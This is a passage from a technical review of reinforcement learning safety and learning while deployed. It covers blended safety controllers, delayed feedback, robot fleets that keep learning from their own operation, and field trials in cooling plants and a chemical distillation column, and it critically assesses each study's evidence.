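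Their method, AutoSafe, mixes the two actions:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{learner} + \lambda\,u_{backup}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0 well inside the recoverable region and 1 at the switching boundary. Blending also reduces exploration near the boundary, because the learner's random noise shrinks by the factor $1-\lambda$. With $m$ for the safety margin, scaled to run from 1 in the interior to 0 at the boundary, the weight is

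$$\lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1}.$$

The parameter $p$ determines how late the backup steps in. Halfway to the boundary, the backup's share is 38% for $p=1$ and less than 1% for $p=10$.

Cao and colleagues motivate this curve by calculating the smallest weight that keeps the probability of an unsafe action below a chosen limit. If the learner's actions leave an average margin of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the backup's action leaves 0.2, then holding the risk to 5% requires a weight of about 0.24. AutoSafe uses the curve instead of computing this weight on the running system, because the estimates would be unreliable. The calculation therefore explains the design but does not guarantee that the risk stays within the limit.

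Blending the learner's action with the backup's does not make the result safe. If an obstacle lies straight ahead and the learner steers left while the backup steers right, an even mixture of the two drives into it. The researchers point out that a mixture of two permitted actions is itself permitted, but "permitted" here means within the actuators' limits, not clear of obstacles. The plant's protection comes from AutoSafe's switch at the boundary, where the backup takes over completely.

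AutoSafe was compared with seven other methods on four simulated tasks before it was tried on a physical cart-pole. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, regulating blood glucose with insulin, flying a quadrotor to a target and steering a four-legged robot over uneven ground. Each entry gives the average return over five runs, where higher is better, followed by the average number of violations.

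| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without protection | 479; 74 | −155; 24 | 0.6; 2,437 | 602; 1,896 |
| Simplex with a hard switch | 385; 0 | −124; 0 | 18; 50 | 1,881; 0.2 |
| barrier filter | 448; 44 | −143; 13 | 132; 877 | 13; 17,502 |
| learned correction added to the backup | 478; 16 | −503; 48 | 0.4; 1,259 | 1,494; 523 |
| AdaLam | 474; 40 | −384; 0 | 89; 47,150 | 477; 961 |
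| AutoSafe | 478; 0 | −131; 0 | 741; 0 | 2,015; 0 |

AutoSafe is the only method with no violations on any task. The evidence that blending learns better than switching is weaker than Cao and colleagues suggest. Hard switching does much worse only on the quadrotor, although they say it does so on both of the harder tasks. On the four-legged robot, the returns of 2,015 and 1,881 have standard deviations of 758 and 462, so five runs are too few to show a difference, and the Simplex system had only one violation across all five. On glucose, the hard switch had the better return.

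The barrier filter's results are stranger, because on the four-legged robot it allowed about nine times as many violations as SAC without any protection. A valid barrier filter keeps the plant inside its limits by construction, so this one must have had an unsuitable barrier function, a poor model or too coarse a time step. Its low returns are therefore weak evidence about whether abrupt corrections disturb learning. The same caution applies to the Simplex system on the quadrotor, which would not have averaged 50 violations per run if it had had a correct recoverable region and a timely switch.

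AdaLam, a 2024 method by Tian and colleagues, is a direct forerunner of AutoSafe because it also mixes a learned policy with a safe one. Cao and colleagues report that it chooses the weight purely for performance and has no switch at the boundary, and that violations rose sharply as the safe policy's share fell. On the cart-pole, it averaged 39.8 violations over five runs with a standard deviation of 89.0, which is possible only if one run had 199 violations and the other four had none. An operator who had seen only one of those four runs would have thought the method safe. On glucose, AdaLam avoided violations but earned far less reward than SAC without protection. These results come from a competitor's runs, and AdaLam's own developers might have tuned it better.

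A more direct test of hard switching used the cart-pole alone. The backup always steered the cart towards position 0, while the learner's target was at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m. With the target at 0.1 or 0.2 m, the hard switch's intervention rate fell at first but stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, just as the critic's errors rose sharply. With blending, the learner relied less and less on the backup for all three targets.

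This result does not necessarily contradict the theorem on filtered learning, under which a learner should still reach the best safe policy. The theorem assumes a filter that never blocks a safe action, whereas this Simplex system can block safe actions because it switches at an inner boundary, before the plant is in real danger. Moving that boundary inwards makes the system more conservative, while moving it outwards gives the learner more freedom but led to more violations in Cao and colleagues' tests. The theorem also applies only if the learning algorithm converges, and a neural-network critic may not. Abrupt replacement of actions does not always impair learning, since the simulated car learned well under a filter that replaced its actions outright.

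Blending also weakens the separation between learner and safety layer. AutoSafe trains $p$ together with the policy to increase the return. In the cart-pole test, $p$ rose as the backup's target moved away from the learner's, and the backup's share fell. In effect, training reduced the learner's supervision, within limits the designer had set. Training cannot change the switch at the boundary, so it can remove only the extra caution that blending adds before the boundary. Beyond the boundary, AutoSafe keeps the same reserve as a Simplex system with the same threshold.

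### Feedback that arrives late

All these layers act on current measurements. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, Itkin (2026) simulated the effects of delayed corrective feedback, using an abstract model of a population under an authority, with no physical plant. At each step, 240 agents choose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. Radical behaviour brings the highest reward, but the authority punishes it with a probability that depends on how radical the population was $\Delta$ steps earlier.

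In a simplified version of the model, a small deviation $x$ from equilibrium obeys

$$\dot x(t) = -b\,x(t-\Delta),$$

where $b$ is the strength of the correction. The equilibrium is stable only if $b\Delta<\pi/2$, so doubling the strength of the correction halves the delay that the system tolerates. The mechanism is the same as in the MIT rule, where a correction that arrives too late pushes the wrong way.

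The full simulation compared three kinds of agent, with 50 runs of 500 steps for each setting. Itkin counts a run as a runaway if more than 40% of the agents are radical at any time in its second half. The term slightly overstates the behaviour, because the swings stay bounded and the average share of radical agents never exceeded 30% in such runs.

Agents that used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, ran away in 10% of runs without delay, 62% at a delay of 20 steps and 72% at 30. In a separate experiment with a less abrupt authority, the figure at 20 steps was 66%. Agents that followed a simple threshold rule were stable in every run without delay, but ran away in 96% of runs once the delay reached 8 steps. Agents with a fixed policy never ran away at any delay.

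This result does not support freezing a policy before it goes live, because the fixed-policy agents chose their actions at random, with constant probabilities, and ignored the authority. Like the heater on a timer, they had no feedback loop that could become unstable. Freezing the parameters of a controller on a plant removes the loop through the learner but leaves the loop through the plant, because the controller still responds to every measurement. That makes it much more like the threshold rule, the least stable of the three under delay.

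Itkin concludes that quick reactions to old information cause the instability and that learning partly protects against it. The results with a long delay support this, but those without any delay count against it, because fewer than half the Q-learning runs were stable, while all the threshold-rule runs were. Changing the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.2 made little difference to the number of runaways, so slower learning did not make up for late feedback, at least in this model.

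### When the filter and the simulator share a model

The filter that kept the car free of violations simulated up to 100 steps ahead, which is much easier to do accurately for a simulated car than for a real one. The car had no violations in five runs of 150,000 steps on Circle, which would put the true rate below about 4 per million steps at 95% confidence if the steps were independent. That is impressive for the simulated car, but the figure can't be applied to a car with worn brakes, even after more runs in the same simulator.

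The other filters had a similar advantage. The point robot moved exactly according to the equation used in its filter. Yang and colleagues added noise with an average of zero, which would largely cancel out if it changed at every step, unlike a steady push in one direction. Wu and colleagues trained their filter in the same physics simulator as the players.

A result of zero violations can also depend on the model being almost exactly right. In the earlier barrier-filter example with $\alpha=2$, an unmodelled push of only 0.02, which would be hard to notice in the data, would raise the violation rate from 0% to 100% in sufficiently long runs, though each would pass the limit by only 0.01. An engineer would find it more useful to know how large the model error can grow before violations begin, and how far past the limit they go.

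Simulation can answer that if researchers deliberately give the filter a model that differs from the simulated plant. Barbara and colleagues did something similar when they varied the mass of the cart's pole to test their stability guarantee, and Shojaei tested the spacecraft controller on unfamiliar faults. Such tests cover only the errors somebody thought to include, but they are easy to run, and the papers on the filter experiments with the car, the point robot and the touchdown players report no systematic test of this kind.

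Hardware experiments remove the shared model altogether, but they usually include very few trials. Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot in simulation with their combined method. It walked around obstacles and climbed 30 cm steps without a run-time filter, while a policy trained without the safety terms stumbled on them. They do not report a success rate. Wu and colleagues had their four-legged robot play against a person, ten times as attacker and ten times as defender. With S2C, it avoided violations in 17 of the 20 games (85%), close to the 87.9% in the simulated asymmetric game. With so few games, the result is also consistent with a true rate anywhere between 62% and 97%. With CPO, the robot had no safety violations as defender, but it never stopped the human from scoring.

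## Experiments with robots that improve from their own operation

Robots that keep learning from their own work provide more evidence from hardware than the short trials of policies trained in simulation. The experiments differ mainly in how directly new experience changes the policy in use. The experience may be stored in a memory, used for occasional retraining, used by a separate computer that sends a stream of updates, or used to change the policy on the robot as it works.

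Most of these robots run vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output target positions for the arm's joints. Developers first train the model on human demonstrations, so it is fairly competent before it learns from its own runs. Ordinary motor controllers move the arm to the target positions. The learner cannot change these controllers, which run the fastest control loop, so a bad update is more likely to cause a missed grasp than a growing oscillation.

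### Fixed weights and a growing memory

Dejavu leaves the weights of the policy network unchanged after deployment. The robot adds successful runs to a memory, retrieves those that resemble its current situation and uses them to guide its next actions. Keeping the weights fixed avoids the risk that further training will damage the network, and an engineer can undo a harmful addition to the memory by deleting the record.

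The robot's policy can still change while its weights stay fixed, because each new record can change the robot's actions when the robot retrieves it. The memory would also store a lucky success as a good example, and a memory of only successes gives the robot no direct information about what to avoid.

### Retraining in rounds

$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) introduced RECAP, in which robots collect experience with a fixed policy, engineers retrain it offline, and the robots then collect more experience with the new version. The training data include successes, failures and corrections by people who take over from the robot.

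RECAP trains a value function $V$ to predict the future reward from each state, then uses it to judge each short sequence of $H$ actions by its advantage:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1} r_i + V(s_{t+H}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose the reward is −1 for every time step until the task is done. Before a sequence of 30 actions, the value function predicts 600 more steps, and afterwards it predicts 550. The advantage is −30 − 550 + 600 = 20, so the sequence saved 20 steps compared with the prediction. RECAP labels high-advantage sequences and all human corrections as good. It trains the policy to produce actions that match a given label, and in operation the robot always runs the policy with the label "good".

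In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two rounds of RECAP on a fleet of two-armed robots, with about 60 robot-hours of new data in each. The average score over eight tasks rose from 0.76 to 0.85. Among the four longest tasks, the score for tea making rose from 0.64 to 0.84 and for juice making from 0.66 to 0.82, while cocktail making and shoe packing barely changed.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a single round on five other tasks, starting from a policy that human corrections had already improved. Average success rose from 81.0% to 85.8%, but on the hardest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, it fell from 79.2% to 75.0%. With 120 trials for each policy, that fall could easily be due to chance. In both studies, the researchers reimplemented and changed RECAP, a rival method, so its developers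 might have obtained better results.

The pause between rounds gives engineers a natural opportunity to test a new version before any robot runs it.

### Continuous updates from a separate learner

*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shortened this cycle to minutes. Each robot uploads a run when it ends, and a learner in the cloud trains on a mixture of new runs and old demonstrations. The learner frequently publishes new weights, which reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. A robot loads them only between runs, so the policy never changes during a task and each run's record comes from a single version.

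SOP works with different learning algorithms. The most successful in these experiments was HG-DAgger, in which a person takes over when the robot is about to fail and the policy learns to imitate the person's actions. Wang and colleagues later used a similar system with reinforcement learning. The October 2026 study by Yu and colleagues is much larger and uses no human corrections in the continuous stage.

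| | SOP with HG-DAgger | *Learning while Deploying* | *Learning from Fleet Experience* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 10 | 16 | up to 96 |
| Tasks | shop restocking, laundry folding, box assembly | four kinds of shop restocking; making tea, juice and cocktails; packing shoes | arranging flowers, folding clothes, charging a phone, assembling a stool, packing a phone |
| Length of continuous training | 3 hours | 4 hours | 7–8 hours |
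| New version sent every | 25 training steps | 50 training steps | 500 training steps |
| What people do during training | take over before a failure | take over when a run needs correction | label outcomes, reset scenes, watch for danger |
| Result | 94–98% success | average score of 0.95 | 93.3–99.2% success |

The intervals are only roughly comparable, because a training step may use a different amount of data and time in each system.

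None of the three papers describes a test that a new version must pass before the robots receive it. The release tests discussed earlier would be hard to fit into such short intervals. Yu and colleagues gave each final policy 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. Packing a phone takes about two and a half minutes, so one such test needs about five robot-hours, not counting scene resets. Twenty robots could finish it in about 15 minutes, which would be feasible for a large fleet that releases a version every hour or so.

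The people standing by were the main protection in these experiments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model safety explicitly. People also reset the scene between runs, so the experiments were closer to supervised training sessions than to ordinary service in a shop or home. The robot maker AgiBot took part in all three studies and supplied the robots.

#### More robots, more data

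SOP reached its target of 80% success on restocking in 173.6 minutes with one robot, 126.5 with two and 71.7 with four. Four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one, and total robot time rose from 174 to 287 robot-minutes, though Pan and colleagues call the scaling near-linear. After three hours, the policy trained on four robots had a 92.5% success rate, compared with 80.5% for the policy trained on one. Pan and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on one robot adapts too closely to the quirks of its workstation.

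Yu and colleagues kept the collection time per robot fixed, so a larger fleet also supplied more data. On phone packing, the success rate rose from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96. The largest run produced 9,834 episodes in about seven hours, excluding an hour's break for lunch.

Its policy ran on cloud computers, which sent each robot short sequences of actions in response to its camera images. This creates a hazard that running the policy on the robot would avoid. If a robot's control program crashes and restarts, an action computed before the crash may arrive afterwards and move the arm. The system therefore labels every message with the identity of the program that requested it, and a restarted program discards actions requested before the crash. During the largest run, 30 faults affected 22 robots, but the fleet lost only 1.3% of its total time.

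#### Learning values from a fleet

The reinforcement learner in *Learning while Deploying* has to learn from a reward that arrives only when a run succeeds, often after several minutes. Its critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the value of an action sequence $a$, which lasts one second. A second network learns how the critic's values are distributed over the actions recorded in similar states. The target for the critic is

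$$y = r + \gamma^{H}\, q_\tau(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the state after the sequence, $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards and $q_\tau$ a quantile of that distribution. A high quantile credits the state with what the better recorded actions achieved, without relying on actions that no robot has tried. When the distribution is wide, the learner uses a lower quantile to avoid excessive optimism.

The new policy stays close to a fixed reference policy $\pi_{ref}$, which the developers trained on demonstrations. Its target is

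$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{ref}(a\mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

For values between 0 and 1 and the reported $\lambda=2$, this changes the relative probability of two action sequences by a factor of at most $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$. A task of three to five minutes contains hundreds of sequences, so even small preferences can add up to a large effect.

The average score of 0.95 combines two kinds of score. For the four restocking tasks, it is the success rate, which averaged 0.99. For the four longer tasks, human judges gave each step 1 point for success, 0.5 for an imperfect success or one that needed a retry, and 0 for failure, and the average was 0.91. If a drink took six steps and the robot completed each independently with probability 0.91, it would finish only 57% of the drinks. A robot that always finished but needed one retry at every step would score 0.5. The score therefore measures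 the quality of the work across the task, and a buyer would also want to know how many drinks the robot finished.

### When continued learning made the policy worse

The 96-robot study also contains some of the clearest evidence that learning in operation can damage a good policy. Its algorithm, FERT, imitates only successful runs. When a run fails, FERT takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end and searches the successful runs for similar moments. It then trains more often on the actions the robots took at those moments. Dejavu also uses past successes as a guide, but FERT uses them to change the weights.

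Yu and colleagues varied FERT's settings on phone packing, using 16 robots. The policy succeeded in 79.2% of trials before this stage of learning.

| Change to FERT's standard settings | Success after learning |
|---|---|
| none | 86.7% |
| new version every 100 steps instead of 500 | 75.0% |
| new version every 1,500 steps instead of 500 | 80.0% |
| no search for moments that resemble failures | 64.2% |
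| no extra actions before and after each matched moment | 57.5% |
| faster fading of old priorities | 70.8% |
| slower fading of old priorities | 82.5% |

Four of the six changes left the policy with a lower success rate than it started with. Even the gain with the standard settings is uncertain, since two equally good policies would differ by that much by chance about one time in eight. The gain with 96 robots is much larger and is not in doubt.

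The result without the search is the most surprising, because that learner simply imitated the fleet's own successes. Yu and colleagues prove that such imitation should help under certain conditions. Let $J$ be the policy's probability of success and $T$ the number of action sequences in a run. If the successful runs come from the current policy, then

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\nabla \log \pi(a\mid s)\,\big|\,\text{success}\bigr] = \frac{\nabla J}{T\,J}.$$

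The left side is the average direction in which imitation changes the weights, and the right side points towards a higher success rate. A small enough step in that direction must therefore improve the policy. In the experiment, the thousands of weight updates may have included steps that were too large, and some of the stored runs came from older versions of the policy, which is the policy lag discussed earlier. The success rate fell by 15 percentage points, which does not contradict the theorem because the learner operated outside its conditions.

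Training with small fleets caused a similar problem. With four robots, the success rate on phone packing fell from 79.2% to 50.8%, and with eight it fell to 70.8%. On phone charging, the success rate fell from 60.0% to 40.0% with two robots. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets may collect too few varied successes to match the failures. If so, a fleet that usually works well could make its policy worse when most of its robots are out of service.

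A release test would have caught the largest of these declines easily. Success rates during training might have been a poorer guide, because they varied greatly from robot to robot. In the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most episodes and two others failed in most. An operator who sees more failures on one robot has to work out whether the new version, the robot or its workstation caused them.

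### Learning on the running robot

HIL-SERL, a method that Luo, Xu and colleagues published in 2025, learns on a single robot from demonstrations, human interventions and the robot's own experience. Wang and colleagues say it learns difficult manipulation tasks quickly, but it trains a separate policy from scratch for each task.

A more recent method, RLT, leaves the large model frozen and trains a small network to make limited corrections to its actions. For comparison, Yu and colleagues ran RLT with one robot per task and a person who frequently took over. After about 40 episodes, success on phone packing rose from 79.2% to 85.0%, close to the 86.7% that FERT achieved with 16 robots and far more data. In both cases the difference from the starting policy could be due to chance, but the result suggests that human corrections can replace a lot of autonomous practice. These corrections also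 take a lot of human time. People controlled the robot for about 40% of the time on this task and 80% on stool assembly, where RLT brought no improvement.

A policy failure is riskier on a quadrotor than on an arm with a stable base, because the quadrotor can fall. Researchers found that naive adaptation on a real quadrotor made simulation-trained policies forget earlier behaviour and become unstable. A likely reason is that real flights mostly contain ordinary manoeuvres, and training on them changes weights that also determine how the policy responds to rare situations missing from the new data.

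The proposed remedy, anchor critics, keeps a critic from simulation while another learns from real flights, and the policy has to satisfy both. The simulator can keep supplying situations that would be too rare or dangerous to practise in the air, so the policy is penalised if it gets worse at handling them. But if the simulator is wrong about one of those situations and the real aircraft needs a different response, the simulation critic will penalise the right change.

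A 2026 method for compensating execution errors adapts only a small set of weights, and only between action sequences. Each sequence therefore runs under fixed parameters, which makes it easier to attribute an error to the policy that caused it. Adapting few weights also makes forgetting less likely, but it does not guarantee stability. The controller in the Rohrs counterexample adapted only two gains and still became unstable. If an action sequence is short, the plant may have too little time to respond before the next update.

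In AutoSafe's physical test on a cart-pole, the policy ran on a small embedded device while a workstation trained it and sent it updates. The learner is again separate from the controller, but a cart-pole reacts far faster than a robot folding laundry. In an emergency, AutoSafe's backup controller takes over, as people did in the fleet experiments.

### Rounds or continuous updates?

Pan, Wang and their colleagues argue that retraining in rounds is too slow. By the time a new version arrives, the robots may have repeated the same mistake for hours, or conditions may have changed. However, a policy updated while the robots are working may collapse in ways that are hard to diagnose, because the policy version, the data and the robots' behaviour all change together. The quadrotor study and the failed variants of FERT make this concern credible.

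The comparison in *Learning while Deploying* seems to favour continuous updates:

| Method | New robot-hours | Restocking tasks | Longer tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| demonstrations only | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| RECAP in two rounds | about 120 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| HG-DAgger | about 60 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| *Learning while Deploying*, offline stage only | 0 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
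| *Learning while Deploying*, both stages | about 60 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The full method beat RECAP with about half as much new data, so a shortage of new data does not explain RECAP's worse result. But the two methods also use different learning algorithms, and the new method was already ahead after its offline stage, before it had collected any new data.

The last two rows use the same algorithm and differ by 0.07. That gain combines the effects of new data, human interventions, further training and frequent updates. To isolate the effect of the frequent updates, the researchers would have had to collect 60 robot-hours with a fixed policy and the same amount of human help, then train on that data with the same algorithm. The continuous stage helped less with a simpler value function, raising the score on the longer tasks from 0.72 to 0.78, half the gain of the full method.

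Pan and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, because they tested both HG-DAgger and RECAP with and without SOP. Both algorithms performed substantially better with SOP and typically completed twice as many runs per hour, so the benefit is less likely to come from one particular algorithm. But RECAP without SOP had only two rounds, and Pan and colleagues do not state whether the methods received equal amounts of data and human correction.

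Adding 80 hours of demonstrations raised a partly trained model's success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours with SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The comparison shows the value of data in which people correct the policy's own mistakes. It isn't evidence about speed, because engineers could also collect such data in rounds.

The comparison between FERT and RECAP in the 96-robot study has even larger confounds. On phone packing, RECAP had 458 newly collected runs and one round of training, whereas the largest FERT experiment produced 9,834 runs. RECAP also had human corrections, which FERT did not use at this stage. The difference of 23 percentage points is therefore weak evidence about how often to update.

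FERT's interval test is the most direct evidence because it changes the update interval while keeping the algorithm and fleet size fixed. The standard interval of 500 steps did best. The difference in results between 100 and 500 steps is probably too large to be explained by chance in the trials, while the difference between 500 and 1,500 could be. Yu and colleagues did not report repeated training runs, so either difference could also reflect an unusually good or bad run.

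Very frequent updates may leave too little experience under each version of the policy. If a run of seven and a half hours included all 10,000 steps of the planned learning-rate schedule, 100 steps would take about four and a half minutes, roughly the time a robot needs for one episode and the reset after it. With updates every 100 steps, each version would therefore be replaced after about one attempt per robot, and many of those attempts would have begun under the previous version. With updates every 500 steps, each robot would complete about five attempts per version.

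In experiments with RLinf-USER, a software system for training real robots, more frequent synchronisation also did not always help. Several of the system's developers worked on the 96-robot study too, so the two findings are not fully independent. Both are consistent with the older principle of time-scale separation, but perhaps for a different reason. Fast updates destabilise the feedback loop itself in the MIT rule, whereas in these robots they may give the learner less informative data about each policy.

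Waiting for the whole fleet can also slow data collection. Yu and colleagues replayed the timings of their largest run as if every update had to wait for one new episode from each robot. The fleet would have collected only 33% as many episodes, mostly because fast robots would have stood idle while slow ones finished or people reset their scenes. This is a strong argument against requiring one episode from every robot before each update, but not against RECAP's rounds, in which each robot can complete many episodes at its own pace before training starts.

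None of the three fleet studies tests the main argument for fast updates, which is that robots must adapt when conditions change. The objects and starting positions varied, but the tasks stayed the same throughout training, and nobody altered a robot or workstation midway to measure how quickly performance recovered. A simple experiment could introduce a worn gripper or a new type of box, then compare a fleet updated every few minutes with one that receives a single tested release each day. Researchers could keep the algorithm, data volume and human help the same for both fleets and count the failed runs before each recovered.

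## Records from operating plants, buildings and aircraft

A plant in ordinary service has to serve customers while the weather changes and its parts age, and nobody resets it after a failed attempt. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) found that field applications outside robotics and games were rare and that few were adequately documented. Three cases are known well enough to examine closely. Two involve reinforcement learning, and the third is a much older adaptive autopilot.

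| | Commercial cooling | Distillation column | X-15 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the policy learned | on the plant | in a simulator | in flight |
| How often it changed | daily | occasional new versions | continuously |
| Protection against a bad policy | limits on settings, predicted limits, the plant's own controllers | rule-based limits, alarms, automatic interlocks | an oscillation check inside the learning rule |
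| Who could take over | automatic rules, plant operators, the project team | plant operators | the pilot |
| Comparison | conventional controller on alternate days | earlier manual operation | none |

### Two commercial cooling plants

Large buildings often cool their air with water chilled by machines called chillers, and cooling towers outside release the heat. A rule-based program normally decides which machines run and gives each a setpoint, which is the target for that machine's own feedback controller.

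*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane at two cooling plants. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

Every five minutes the learner recommended setpoints, such as a water temperature for each chiller, and the existing controllers applied them. A hand-written rule chose how many chillers to run. The plant could not switch a chiller on and off more than once in two hours, and the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

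Each decision took four steps:

1. The software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 action constraints, such as a chiller temperature between 40 and 52 °F.
2. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use, along with the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements would reach.
3. The software discarded any combination that seemed likely to break a limit.
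4. In 95% of decisions, it chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In the other 5%, it explored by choosing at random, with a preference for combinations that looked promising but uncertain.

For an upper limit $u$, a combination passed the third step if

$$\mu+\sigma\le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. With a limit of 45 °F, for example, an average prediction of 44.6 °F would pass if the standard deviation was 0.3 °F but fail if it was 0.6 °F. Exploratory actions had to pass the same test. At 288 decisions a day, there would be about 14 of them.

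The limits on actions were certain to hold, but the limits on predicted values depended on the networks' accuracy. Ten networks trained on the same records can make similar predictions that are all wrong. The learner met the limits on predicted values most of the time, about as often as the conventional program did. Both broke some limits because they were so tight.

The conventional program controlled the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the learner's recommendations. Control returned to the program automatically if the learner broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permissible action. The researchers and Trane could also stop the learner by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume. As in the original Simplex design, the backup controller kept control until people decided otherwise.

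#### Learning from a plant that hardly varies

The conventional program had left less than a year of records, and these lacked excitation because many settings never changed. Networks trained on the records largely ignored the settings and predicted energy use from the other measurements. The learner therefore could not use the networks to predict the effect of a different setting. Their average error, the usual measure of accuracy, was low and did not reveal this problem.

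Luo and colleagues therefore tested the networks against a few dozen relationships that engineers already understood, for example that running two chillers uses more energy than running one when little cooling is needed. The score on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model. To raise the score, the team removed misleading inputs and eventually trained only on data from the learner's own operation, although the conventional program had supplied about ten times as much data.

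The team retrained the networks every day on the data collected so far. A new water-flow setpoint took effect within about five minutes, so the policy changed much more slowly than that part of the plant responded. Daily retraining in effect released a new policy each day, but the paper does not state whether each version had to pass the tests.

#### What the savings measure

The learner and Trane's conventional program ran each plant on alternate days for about three months. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learner used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane's program was a strong baseline because engineers had tuned it while preparing the plants for the trial.

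This is good evidence that the whole system saved energy under those conditions, but much weaker evidence that daily learning contributed. Savings grew during the trial that Luo and colleagues plot over time, and they give more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather as possible reasons. Nobody ran a frozen copy of the policy for comparison. The researchers also report no tests with individual components removed, because conditions changed too much to compare versions in the time available. The hand-written rule for the number of chillers may have produced part of the savings.

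One of the reported improvements could have been an undetected violation of a temperature limit. A chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the maximum was 45 °F. The learner set the chiller to 47 °F, and the shared thermometer then read 45 °F. If the shared thermometer was accurate, the learner had correctly compensated for a badly calibrated chiller. If it read 2 °F too low, the water was at 47 °F, and the safety check could not detect the violation because it used the faulty reading.

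Rawat's 2026 survey still classes this work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count the cooling of Google's own data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it requires a public first-hand source showing that the controller uses reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. But the distinction between the two methods is slight, since their system predicts the next 15 minutes for each possible action and picks the best, which is close to predictive control with a learned model.

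### A distillation column in Japan

The second case is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. The plant had tried and failed to automate this with conventional controllers.

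Yokogawa (2022), a manufacturer of industrial control systems, announced that a reinforcement learning policy had controlled the column for 35 consecutive days. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). The plant belonged to JSR at the time, and the business is now ENEOS Materials. Almost all the available evidence comes from Yokogawa, which sells the technology, and its customer.

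#### Training and approval

*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored Control Global report from a Yokogawa conference, describes a policy that learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then examined how it would have acted on past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. They also checked it on live data and asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they returned to training.

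For the next six months, the policy only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. This tests more than shadow mode does, because accepted recommendations act on the plant and engineers see the results. But rejected recommendations remain untested, and a policy that behaves well when an operator checks each action may not behave well without those checks.

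When the policy took control, it set the valves directly, which gave it more authority than the learner in the cooling trials, which only chose targets for other controllers. Rule-based limits restricted its actions. The existing alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks, which automatically block an operation unless certain conditions hold. Operators could stop the policy and return to conventional operation at any time.

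#### From 35 days to four years

The first run lasted 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports no manual takeovers and no product outside specification. If takeovers are independent events, 35 days without one is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one every 12 days.

The operators never took over from the policy, but they were not always comfortable with it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several times during the run to ask if they could stop the policy, because it moved the valves in ways they had not considered. An intervention rate of zero can therefore result from instructions to leave the controller alone as well as from confidence in it. The operators' worries seem to have been unfounded here, and they later became comfortable with the policy.

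The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that the company had then adopted the policy for regular use. Outdoor temperatures had varied by about 40 °C over the year, and Yokogawa reported no problems. According to an ENEOS manager, the system had run for more than four years by the 2026 conference, through regular shutdowns and without problems attributed to the model. This record is much stronger evidence of reliability than the first 35 days, provided that the company recorded and disclosed every problem.

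Yokogawa's accounts differ somewhat on how well the policy worked after changes to the plant. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a routine shutdown. In the later article, it said that a new version, with higher stability, began operating in April 2022 after a shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, they are better evidence for retraining after a change than for the robustness of one fixed policy.

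The announcement also claims a 40% reduction in steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions. The baseline is the steam that operators used to maintain the liquid level under manual control. If level control had accounted for a tenth of the column's steam, for example, the saving would have been 4% of the total. The plant also did not alternate between the policy and another automatic controller. Part of the benefit may come simply from moving both valves together, which the staff say a person can't do, and a newly designed predictive controller might have achieved some of the same savings.

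The case supports training away from the plant and releasing new versions rarely. It provides no evidence about learning during operation, because the policy learned on a simulator and engineers produced the new versions. When Yokogawa interviewed the plant's staff, they were building another model, which they hoped would keep the liquid level within about 2% of the target instead of 5%. They planned to roll back to the existing version if the new one failed.

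### The X-15 accident

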